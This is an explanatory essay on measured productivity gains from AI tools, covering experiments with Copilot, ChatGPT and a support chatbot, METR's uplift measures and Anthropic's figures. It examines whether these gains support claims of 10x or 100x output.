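# Productivity gains from AI assistance, and whether they extrapolate to 10x or 100x

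## The question and the five steps of the argument

Since 2022, economists and computer scientists have run experiments to measure how much faster or better people work with AI tools. Most of these tools run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write text or computer code on request. Most of the early results were gains in the tens of percent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier findings about programming, including speed-ups of 21% and 56% on tasks that researchers made up for their experiments, and output increases of 14 to 51% in developers' ordinary work.

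Some forecasts are much larger. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes three possible futures. In the first, AI models stop improving and today's models spread through the economy. Even then, Anthropic expects companies with 100 employees to increasingly match the output of companies with 1,000, because each employee will direct a "pyramid of agents" (an agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). In the second, AI does much of the work of developing AI, while people still set the research directions and judge the results. Companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. The essay gives no such figure for the third future, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic considers the first future unlikely and thinks its own evidence points to the second.

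Per person, those are factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. Other executives have made similar claims. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, cited scientists who say they are two or three times more productive than before AI. Three sentences later, he considered what would happen if researchers could do ten years' work in one year, or even one month, a factor of 10 or 120. In November 2026, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said that teams using AI well could produce up to 10 times the output of their colleagues, according to IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026).

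A worker who gets a quarter more done is still far from doing the job of a hundred. Several separate steps determine whether evidence of the smaller gain gives any support to claims of the larger one. It helps to put all the numbers on one scale before setting out those steps.

### Turning percentages into multipliers

A productivity multiplier is a person's output per hour with AI divided by their output per hour without it. A multiplier of 2x means that output per hour doubles with AI, 1x means that it doesn't change, and anything below 1x means that it falls. Studies rarely report their results in this form. Some report the percentage change in the time a task takes, and others the percentage change in the number of tasks people finish. These two percentages convert to multipliers differently.

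| Reported result | Arithmetic | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less time | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.558) | 2.26x |
| 26% more tasks | 1 + 0.26 | 1.26x |
| 19% more time | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.19) | 0.84x |
| 90% less time | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.90) | 10x |
| 99% less time | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) | 100x |

The top row comes from an experiment with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests code as a person types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with Copilot took 71.17 minutes on average to finish a set task, while programmers without it took 160.89 minutes, or 2.26 times as long. The 26% is the pooled result of trials at three companies, reported in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The 19% is the slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured among experienced developers in early 2025.

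A percentage reduction in time is easily confused with a percentage increase in output. Peng and colleagues refer at one point to a "55.8% increase in productivity", which taken literally would be 1.56x and understates their result. In the Fortune article *BofA says you'll be 10x more productive with AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that software developers are "completing 55% more work" with AI tools, which looks like the Copilot time saving restated as extra output. The word "faster" is also ambiguous. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial at Google, developers with AI were about 21% faster. The multiplier is 1.27x if that means 21% less time, and 1.21x if it means 21% more work per hour. This difference is small, but at 90% the two readings give 10x and 1.9x.

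The closer the time saved gets to 100%, the more each extra percentage point also raises the multiplier. Taking 50% less time is a 2x gain, 90% less is 10x, and 99% less is 100x. At 10x, an eight-hour day's work takes 48 minutes, and at 100x it takes just under five.

Sometimes a "10x" multiplies something other than productivity. According to the headline of Lichtenberg's article, readers will be 10 times more productive. But the article explains that Bank of America's economists had argued that AI's current contribution to productivity, which they put at 0.1% a year, could become ten times larger. That would be 1% a year, or an annual multiplier of 1.01x.

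The Copilot figure of 2.26x is a task speed-up, meaning the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A person's productivity multiplier covers everything that person does, including meetings. METR, which evaluates AI models and ran the trial by Becker and colleagues, looked at both measures in a small analysis of its own staff. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of work that seven employees had done with Claude Code, a coding agent that writes, runs and revises code by itself, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The analysis's author treats them as a soft upper limit on the productivity multiplier and believes the true multiplier is substantially lower, because people use the agent where they expect it to help and sometimes do jobs with it that they would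 otherwise have skipped.

### Three kinds of study

The evidence comes mainly from three kinds of study. One is the randomised trial, in which chance decides who can use AI or on which tasks. Peng and colleagues randomly split 95 freelance programmers into a group with Copilot and a group without. Becker and colleagues randomised tasks instead of people. Their 16 developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should differ on average only in the use of AI, so the researchers can attribute the difference in results to AI. Strictly, that conclusion holds only for the people and tasks in the trial.

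When researchers can't randomise who uses AI, they compare how workers or firms change after adopting it with how similar workers or firms that haven't adopted it change over the same period. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) does this with records from 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a slow quarter across the industry, but not the effect of other changes specific to the adopters. If a firm buys an AI tool in the same month that it hires a better head of engineering, the estimated effect of the tool will include the effect of the hire.

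The third method is to survey workers. A survey is cheap to run and can cover a person's whole job, which trials rarely do. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. To give these answers, respondents had to compare their work with how they imagined it would be without AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group surveyed, and METR suspects that they had in mind earlier findings of a gap between how much AI seems to help and how much it actually helps.

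Trials and comparisons usually come with a confidence interval, which shows how much the result could be due to chance. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true average effect about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. For the Copilot experiment, the interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or a speedup of 1.27x to about 9x. The experiment was therefore good evidence that Copilot helped with the task, but it did not measure the size of the effect precisely. The three-company trials included 4,867 developers in total, but their interval still runs from roughly 6% to 46% more tasks, or 1.06x to 1.46x. Even a narrow interval would not show whether the task resembles the rest of anyone's work, because it accounts only for chance.

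### The argument for 10x or 100x

Few people who expect 10x or 100x spell out how they get there from results like these. Their reasoning, put as generously as possible, has five premises:

1. The measured gains are real. People with AI get more useful work done, and AI is the reason.
2. The gains carry over from the tasks that researchers have studied to other tasks.
3. The gains add up, so that faster tasks mean a matching rise in the total output of a worker, a firm or a research field.
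4. The gains keep growing as AI models improve.
5. The gains compound, because AI speeds up the making of better AI.

Whether a productivity gain is real depends partly on what was measured. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company also polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and it expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The premise is about the gain that remains after such corrections.

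The question of carrying over is whether the gain also holds for tasks that nobody timed. Everyone in the Copilot experiment did the same exercise, which was to write a simple program that answers requests for web pages. Peng and colleagues wrote that more research was needed to know how the result generalises. To indicate what it would be worth if it did, they noted that the United States had over 4.6 million people in computer and mathematical occupations in 2021, who earned $464.8 billion, or roughly 2% of the country's GDP. This is the mildest extrapolation, from one exercise to one group of occupations. The claims about Altman's scientists and Anthropic's 100-person companies require the gain to hold for nearly everything that people do at work.

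Even if it does hold for most tasks, total output may rise by less than the tasks speed up if there is a bottleneck, a step that stays slow and that everything has to pass through. Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton likewise found that AI raised coding productivity at their firms by more than it raised software output. So the third premise holds only if bottlenecks are minor or organisations can find and clear them as they appear.

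The premise about growth rests on how quickly models are improving. Anthropic's essay relies on METR's measurements of the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the essay, the time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. These figures measure what models can do alone. To infer a productivity multiplier from them, we have to assume that people also get substantially more done when they work with a more capable model. The answers to METR's survey do rise from year to year, but much more slowly than the time horizon.

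Compounding differs from steady growth because the pace of improvement itself increases. With human researchers doing all the work, models could keep improving at a steady pace, and the multiplier would rise steadily with them. If AI makes the researchers faster, better models arrive sooner and make the researchers faster still. Altman calls the present state "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the point at which AI systems build their successors without people. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR had found most informative out of the published version, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

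The number of premises a claim needs depends on its size. Any claim that a whole worker or firm will be 10 times more productive needs the gains to be real, to carry over and to add up. Whether the gains must also keep growing depends on the starting point. Reaching 10x takes a further factor of about eight from the 1.26x of the three-company trials, and more than four from Copilot's 2.26x, so a claim that starts from these early experiments needs growth as well. Anthropic's first future doesn't need growth, because the models in it have stopped improving. But it needs much stronger versions of the other premises. Today's models must already be good enough, across nearly all of a company's work, to make each employee ten times as productive once the company has learned to use them. Levie's claim is also of this type, since it emphasizes teams that redesign their work around AI.

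A claim of 100x needs the gains to be real, carry over, add up and keep growing. It needs the fifth step, compounding, only if 100x is to arrive within a few years. From 2.26x it takes between five and six doublings to reach 100x, and if the multiplier doubled at regular intervals for long enough, it would get there without AI helping to build AI. But people who make such claims usually have a shorter wait in mind. Anthropic describes its second future, the one with the work of 10,000 or 100,000 people, as one of "compounding efficiency gains", and Altman relies on faster AI research to reach a decade's work in a month.

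## What "ten times more productive" can mean

When AI speeds up some tasks more than others, people change what they work on. An engineer who can write code in half the time will probably write more code. She then does different work with AI than she would without it, so anyone comparing the two has to decide which work to time. In a May 2026 note, METR describes three ways to make the comparison, which it calls measures of uplift.

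Uplift on old tasks is the time a person's work on a typical day took before AI, divided by the time the same work would take with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time that the work the person chooses to do now that AI is available would take without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift in value is the factor by which the value of the person's whole output rises after they have rearranged their time.

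Someone who reads that a worker has become 10 times more productive will probably assume that the worker produces 10 times as much value. The evidence is often closer to uplift on new tasks, because that is the easiest of the three to estimate. It only requires looking at last week's work and guessing how long it would have taken without AI. METR's analysis of its staff's Claude Code records used this method and estimated speed-ups of 1.5x to 13x.

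### One engineer, three answers

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

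Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift on old tasks of 1.33x. Her new day's work takes eight hours and would take 12 without AI, an uplift on new tasks of 1.5x. METR supposes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Her day's work was then worth 4 before AI and is worth about 5.66 with it, an uplift in value of 1.41x.

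Uplift in value falls between uplift on old tasks, which is a floor, and uplift on new tasks, which is a ceiling. The engineer could have used the two hours she saved to do a third more of everything, so if she prefers another mix, she presumably gets at least as much value from it. Uplift on new tasks is a ceiling because it assumes that without AI she would have done the same new mix, which only makes sense with AI. Her new day's work would take 12 hours by hand, but in 11.3 hours by hand she could write 5.66 documents and 5.66 pull requests, which are worth just as much by METR's formula.

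The three measures differ more as the speed-up grows. In METR's second case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to finish four documents and four fifths of a pull request a day, and now finishes four of each. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, and the new day's work would take 24 hours without it. The last row of this table applies the same arithmetic to a speed-up of 100.

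| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x (+33%) | 1.41x (+41%) | 1.5x (+50%) |
| 5x | 1.67x (+67%) | 2.24x (+124%) | 3x (+200%) |
| 100x | 1.98x (+98%) | 10x (+900%) | 50.5x (+4,950%) |

So one engineer could truthfully report that she is twice, 10 times or 50 times as productive. The 10x figure depends heavily on the square root, and so on the assumption that a hundred times as many pull requests, with no more documents than before, are worth 10 times as much. If every pull request needed its own document, she would produce at most 1.98 times as much value.

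Economists have dealt with the same problem for a century in measuring the cost of living. A task's duration corresponds to a price, and the working day to a budget. The Laspeyres index measures how prices have changed for last year's shopping basket, and the Paasche index does the same for this year's. Neither allows properly for people switching to whatever has become cheaper. In 1924 the Russian economist A. A. Konüs defined a true index as the change in the least a household must spend to keep the same standard of living. Diewert (2021) explains in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* that the Laspeyres index is at or above the true index and the Paasche index is at or below it. Uplift is the inverse of a price index, because if a day's work takes three quarters of the time, there is room for a third more work. The order therefore reverses, and uplift measured on old tasks is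 the smallest of the three.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) spells out the assumptions the proof needs. One is that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. Without it, there is no single uplift in value, because the answer depends on whether one starts from the old level of output or the new one. Diewert calls this assumption fairly restrictive for households, since it implies that people who grow richer buy more of everything in equal proportion, which they don't. The assumption probably does little harm for a gain of a third, but it is a lot to assume for a gain of 10x, because an engineer who gets ten times as much done may well have run out of useful documents to write.

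People must also know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. Suppose that AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and spends six hours a day on pull requests. Her uplift on new tasks is then 1.25x, below the 1.33x on old tasks, and her uplift in value is lower still, at 1.22x. Developers made this kind of mistake in the trial by Becker and colleagues, where they thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

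Still, self-reports fit the predicted order. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median estimate of the change in speed was 3x, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x.

The measures are also easy to mix by accident. In 2025, Anthropic estimated the aggregate productivity gain from its Claude chatbot at about 17%. It combined the share of pre-AI work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11% when weighted by wages, with an 80% time saving measured on requests that people chose to bring to Claude. METR doubts that these two figures can be combined. Someone who writes memos at work will bring Claude the memos it is good at, and a fivefold speed-up on those may not hold for the rest.

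### Cadillac tasks

The measures differ most for work that nobody used to do because it took too long. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and gains much less value than the time saving suggests. The image comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a 2026 draft by Tom Cunningham of METR, which compares language models to a discount that brings a Cadillac down to the price of a Toyota and leaves the prices of other cars unchanged. A Toyota driver who takes the offer gets a nicer car, but gains less than the full difference in price, because he would never have paid full price for the Cadillac.

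Kwa (2026), also at METR, gives the examples of colleagues diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Cunningham and Whitfill add that one of them started making his own apps once a Claude model could produce a working app in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken him months and now takes minutes. They think it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had soared, because he had made almost no personal software before, and so can't have thought it worth much relative to the effort.

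Cunningham illustrates the general problem by imagining a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Suppose someone who never bought gold before now spends 1% of their income on gold door handles and pans. Judged by what they bought before, they seem to gain nothing from the machine. But the gold goods would have cost their entire income at the old price, so judged by what they buy now, the machine appears to have doubled their income. The actual gain is far smaller, because gold pans are only slightly better than ordinary ones.

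Cunningham gives an example from his own work with a speed-up of about 100x. Say he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT, and the same reviews would take him eight hours without it. He then seems to fit 16 hours of work into an eight-hour day, an uplift on new tasks of 2x. Now suppose, as he does, that he also spent five minutes a day on reviews before ChatGPT existed. His uplift on old tasks is only 1.01x, because ChatGPT can save him at most those five minutes. To estimate the gain in value, METR's formula takes the square root of the speed-up when the task fills half the day. Five minutes is a 96th of the day, so here it takes the 96th root, and value rises by about 5%, compared with 10x for the engineer who had the same speed-up on half her work.

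Cunningham guesses that he gets through 16 hours' work in eight, but that his true productivity gain is far below a doubling, because the extra work is mostly fact-checking, reviews and charts that he would otherwise have skipped.

Cadillac tasks still have some value. Kwa reasons that if people choose to spend an hour on a task that AI has made 25 times faster, that hour must be worth at least as much to them as another hour of their core work. An hour of the same task by hand would therefore be worth at least a 25th as much. This lower bound falls as the speed-up rises, to only 1% at 100x, so we learn less about a task's value when the time savings are larger. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

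### Work that was impossible before

Some new work is very valuable, though, and measuring uplift only on old tasks leaves it out. METR itself warns that measures of speed can miss higher-value tasks that AI makes possible. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks staff at AI companies are moving partly towards less valuable tasks that AI is good at, and partly towards tasks for which they used to lack the skills or knowledge (*My picture of the present in AI*, 2026).

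If a task was truly impossible without AI, it adds nothing to uplift on old tasks and makes uplift on new tasks infinite. Statisticians face the same difficulty when a new product appears, since it had no price the year before. They handle this with the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. Diewert shows that statistics that ignore new products understate how much better off people have become, by an amount that depends on the gap between the reservation price and the actual price.

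The same idea applies to working time. Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of her time on a kind of task she never did before. Each task takes an hour with AI, and she would have done it if it took anything less than five hours. If nothing else has changed, one of Diewert's formulas gives an uplift in value of 1.17x (the ratio of five hours to one, raised to half the task's share of her time). The result doesn't depend on how long the task would have taken her without AI, or whether she could have done it at all. If she spent half her time on such work, and would have done it even at 100 hours a task, the formula gives 3.2x. New work can therefore multiply the value of what someone produces, provided they would have done it even if it took many times as long.

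The app builder evidently would not have, since he didn't bother even after earlier coding tools had cut the effort a good deal. For other people and tasks, the reservation price is unknown, but researchers could measure it. Cunningham suggests adding an artificial delay, such as five minutes of CAPTCHAs, and seeing which tasks people then drop.

### When AI writes 90% of the code

Greenblatt has also sorted out what productivity claims can mean for a whole company. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he was responding to the 4x that Anthropic's staff had reported, and complained that nobody outside could tell what it was a multiple of. He distinguishes four notions:

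- Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to do as well without AI as it does with it.
- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times more people the company would need, with the same mix of skills and knowledge but no AI.
- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
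- The share of work done by AI is a percentage, such as the proportion of lines of code that AI wrote.

Serial labour acceleration is close to METR's uplift in value, and current work acceleration is the same as uplift on new tasks. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that engineers at the leading AI companies might truthfully answer 3x to 20x when asked about their current work acceleration, even though their serial labour acceleration was about 1.6x.

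The difference between serial and parallel matters for the forecasts of 10x and 100x. Altman's claim about ten years of research in one year is serial. Anthropic's claim about a company of 100 people matching one of 1,000 is parallel, and weaker, because a team ten times as large achieves less than the original team working ten times as fast. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they won't double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

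Suppose AI writes 90% of the code for a team of ten engineers. Coding still fills half of their 40-hour week, as it did before AI, but they now produce three times as much code in those 20 hours. Without AI, each engineer would need 80 hours to do what they now do in a week, so their current work acceleration is 2x. With METR's square root, their serial labour acceleration is about 1.7x. To match that by hiring instead, the company would need more than 17 engineers in total.

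None of those calculations used the 90% figure. AI could write 90% of the code on a team that produces ten times as much as before, or on one that produces no more than before because it spends all the time saved on writing instructions and fixing mistakes. Getting from 90% to 10x requires assuming that because people now do a tenth of the work, each must be doing the work of ten. The same reasoning would make Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, infinitely productive, because AI writes all of his code, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026).

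Greenblatt considered a real version of the case in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He thought AI wrote nearer 50% of merged code, and that the share was closer to 90% only if one counted scripts run once and thrown away. He guessed that even if AI did write 90% of merged code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, which raises the share but adds little to output. One commenter doubted this, arguing that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so 90% of merged code should mean at least a 4x gain.

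Review keeps out bad code, but sound code can still not have been worth writing. Coding also takes up only half the week, so even if AI wrote all the code a team used to write, instantly and for free, its uplift on the team's old tasks could not exceed 2x.

Since then, the share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude has risen, to more than 80% by May 2026, according to the company. Kwa has estimated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, measured against 2021 to 2024, means for a researcher's whole output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or 2.83. Some of the extra code is probably padding. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for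 padding, and assuming AI helps less with the code that matters most, Kwa gets about 1.8x to 2.1x.

Kwa's best guess is about 2.5x, which some colleagues at METR dispute. That is higher than Greenblatt's guess for the weaker models of 2025 and well below the commenter's 4x. Under the same square-root relationship, a 4x gain would require 16 times as much code of the same quality as before, and Anthropic's researchers would need to produce 100 times as much to reach 10x through coding alone.

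## What the first experiments measured, 2022 to 2024

Software companies have replaced the tools used in the early experiments. The first version of ChatGPT, for example, couldn't look anything up. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) reports that the best score on a standard test of fixing real software faults has since risen from about 2% to 78%. The early figures still matter because people use them as the starting point for projections. Most of them come from four studies, two of which set people exercises and two of which followed them in their ordinary jobs.

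### Exercises set by researchers

The Copilot experiment took place in May and June 2022, just before the tool became generally available. Peng and colleagues recruited programmers through the freelancing website Upwork. The programmers averaged six years' experience, and most came from India and Pakistan. Pay ranged from $20 for taking over two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within half an hour. The program only had to read a request written as text and return the right text in response. It didn't have to handle any network traffic, and the instructions described it as a "toy". Timing ended when the code first passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could see in advance.

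The comparison of 71 minutes with 161 minutes includes only people who finished the task, 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without. Four of them, all without Copilot, took more than five hours, but the result holds without them. Nobody assessed the code's quality beyond running the 12 tests. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells Copilot.

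Afterwards, participants who had used Copilot guessed that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average, less than the measured gain. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, also guessed 35%. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated their tools' effect, so self-reports can be wrong in either direction.

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), tested ChatGPT on writing tasks in January and February 2023. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute tasks typical of their occupation, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT. The other half signed up for a document editor they didn't need, so that both groups had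 to sign up for something.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a time saving of 40% or a speed-up of about 1.7x. People from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had been offered ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group's marks were 18% higher. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as either of these in fewer than one experiment in a thousand (p < 0.001). The gain from using ChatGPT was probably somewhat larger, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and some of the control group did.

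ChatGPT did most of the work in the group that used it. A third of the group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and spending longer didn't improve their marks. When Noy and Zhang had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, it scored as well as the texts people had submitted with its help. In *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) call this "passive pasting" and see it more as automation than as an improvement in skill.

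If the person adds nothing and the first draft is good enough to send, a company could leave the person out, and a 27-minute task would take seconds. Someone who expects 10x could reasonably find this encouraging. But Noy and Zhang had picked tasks that needed no knowledge of a particular company and no precise facts, partly because checking the facts in everyone's answers would have cost too much. They expected the direct gains in the real economy to be somewhat lower. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, about a third of the participants not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

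### Ordinary jobs

The largest early study of people in their usual work, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), used the records of 5,172 customer support workers who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines. In late 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the company began giving workers an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. The 1,636 workers who received it started at different times, largely because there were only two trainers. This let the researchers compare how workers changed after getting the assistant with how others changed over the same months.

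Agents resolved about two problems per hour before they had the assistant and 0.30 more with it, a gain of 15%. Each chat became only 8.5% shorter, but agents also handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, and the agents they chose were already faster than those who never got it, so the estimated gain depends on how one corrects for this difference. It is 24% after correcting only for differences between months and locations, and 15% after also correcting for each agent's earlier performance and length of service. A third method uses the date when an agent's team first got access instead of the date when the agent did, and gives a gain of 0.55 resolutions per hour, or about 28%. The evidence that the assistant helped is good, because all three estimates are positive and a pilot with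 about 50 agents also had a positive result, but the 15% figure is only approximate.

The support agents' gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level, even though they followed their assistant's advice more closely over time. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) argued, by contrast, that Copilot had a "large runway" for raising productivity further, because users were still accepting a growing share of its suggestions after six months. But users can accept more suggestions without finishing more work.

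The trials in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* had the advantage of random assignment in ordinary jobs. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to some developers before others. The main outcome was pull requests completed per developer per week. The pooled gain of 26% combines three very different results. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

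| Company | Developers | Head start with Copilot | Change in pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | about eight months | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 320 | about five months | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | up to six weeks | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three | | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. The pooled figure gives more weight to more precise trials, so Microsoft accounts for nearly two thirds of it. The manufacturer had the most developers but accounts for only about 6%, because all of them had access within weeks. Pull requests are also a noisy measure, and Microsoft's developers completed none in 63% of weeks.

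Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. The 26% is an estimate of Copilot's effect on people who adopted it because of the offer, so a manager who only made the tool available would have seen a smaller rise overall.

Accenture had also started another trial, which it abandoned after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. That trial gave a rough estimate of a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including it would lower the pooled gain to 21%. The researchers also compared adopters with non-adopters without relying only on the random assignment, and found a gain of 6% overall, with 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture. A projection that starts from 26% should probably include the whole interval, from 6% to 46%, because compounding those two rates over ten years gives very different results.

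Evidence on code quality was mixed. Microsoft's reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%, perhaps because developers were accepting suggestions and compiling them to see whether they worked.

### Who gained most

In all four studies, less experienced or less skilled people tended to gain more, although the evidence is weaker for programmers. Peng and colleagues found a larger benefit for people with fewer years of programming, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In Noy and Zhang's study, writers with low marks on the first task improved by one to two points on a seven-point scale and saved about ten minutes. Those with high marks saved the same time but didn't write any better.

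The pattern is clearest in customer support, where the less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more problems per hour with the assistant. (An earlier version of the paper put this gain at 34% and the average for all agents at 14%, and people still quote those figures.) Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

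Brynjolfsson and colleagues' plausible explanation is that the assistant passed on to novices much of what the best agents knew. Its maker had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The novices seem to have learned some of what those agents knew, because they stayed faster than before even when the assistant was down.

If most of the gain came from copying the best agents, it can't grow any further once everyone works like them. A gain of a third for novices fits this explanation, but it gives little reason to expect 10x for anyone, especially the engineers and scientists in most claims of 10x, who are already very good at their jobs. An AI system better than the best people would not face the same limit, but we can't infer from the early studies how much it would help.

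Even then there were exceptions, such as Google's 2024 trial, in which more experienced developers saw the bigger effects. Alex Imas notes this in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), a running review of the evidence.

### What the output was worth

The four studies measured output as programs that passed tests, graded texts written only for the experiment, resolved chats, and completed pull requests. All of these are easy to count or score, and most take a few minutes to a few hours. None of the studies measured the final value of the output. Resolved chats come closest, since a support department exists to solve customers' problems.

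A few experiments of the period did measure revenue, profit or sales. Imas describes one by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, who gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4, reachable through WhatsApp, and gave the rest an ordinary business guide. After five months, the adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, and those that had been doing badly did 8 to 10% worse. Imas also lists seven field experiments by Fang, Yuan and colleagues, in which customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2%. Those gains came from AI that dealt with customers directly, so they don't measure how much more a worker can do with an assistant.

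In November 2024, a paper seemed to supply what was missing. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, was about 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. According to the paper, the company had randomized the order in which its research teams received an AI tool for discovering materials. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

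This was much better evidence for projections of faster science than an experiment with a toy web server. It covered research, followed discoveries through to products, and found that the people who gained most were already the best. Economists and journalists cited it widely, and Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two well-known MIT economists, praised it.

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the website that hosted it. Acemoglu and Autor had already taken concerns about the paper to the university. MIT did not publish the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law and its own policy, so the public doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

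AI may still help in discovering materials, but this case shows how much influence a single unreplicated paper could have in 2024. Without it, there was almost no early evidence for a large gain in scientific output. Readers had to take the data on trust because the company was anonymous, though this was not suspicious in itself, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't name theirs either. Much of the literature also appeared before peer review. Alenezi (2026), in *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, notes that more than half of the publications on language models in software engineering first came out as preprints.

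### The range of 15 to 50%

Taken together, reviews of the early results put the usual productivity gain at roughly 15 to 50%. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys and trials of coding assistants often find speed-ups of 12 to 25%. Li and colleagues give a range of 26 to 56% for controlled experiments on coding. Imas's review, which covers many occupations, reports gains ranging from modest to more than 50%.

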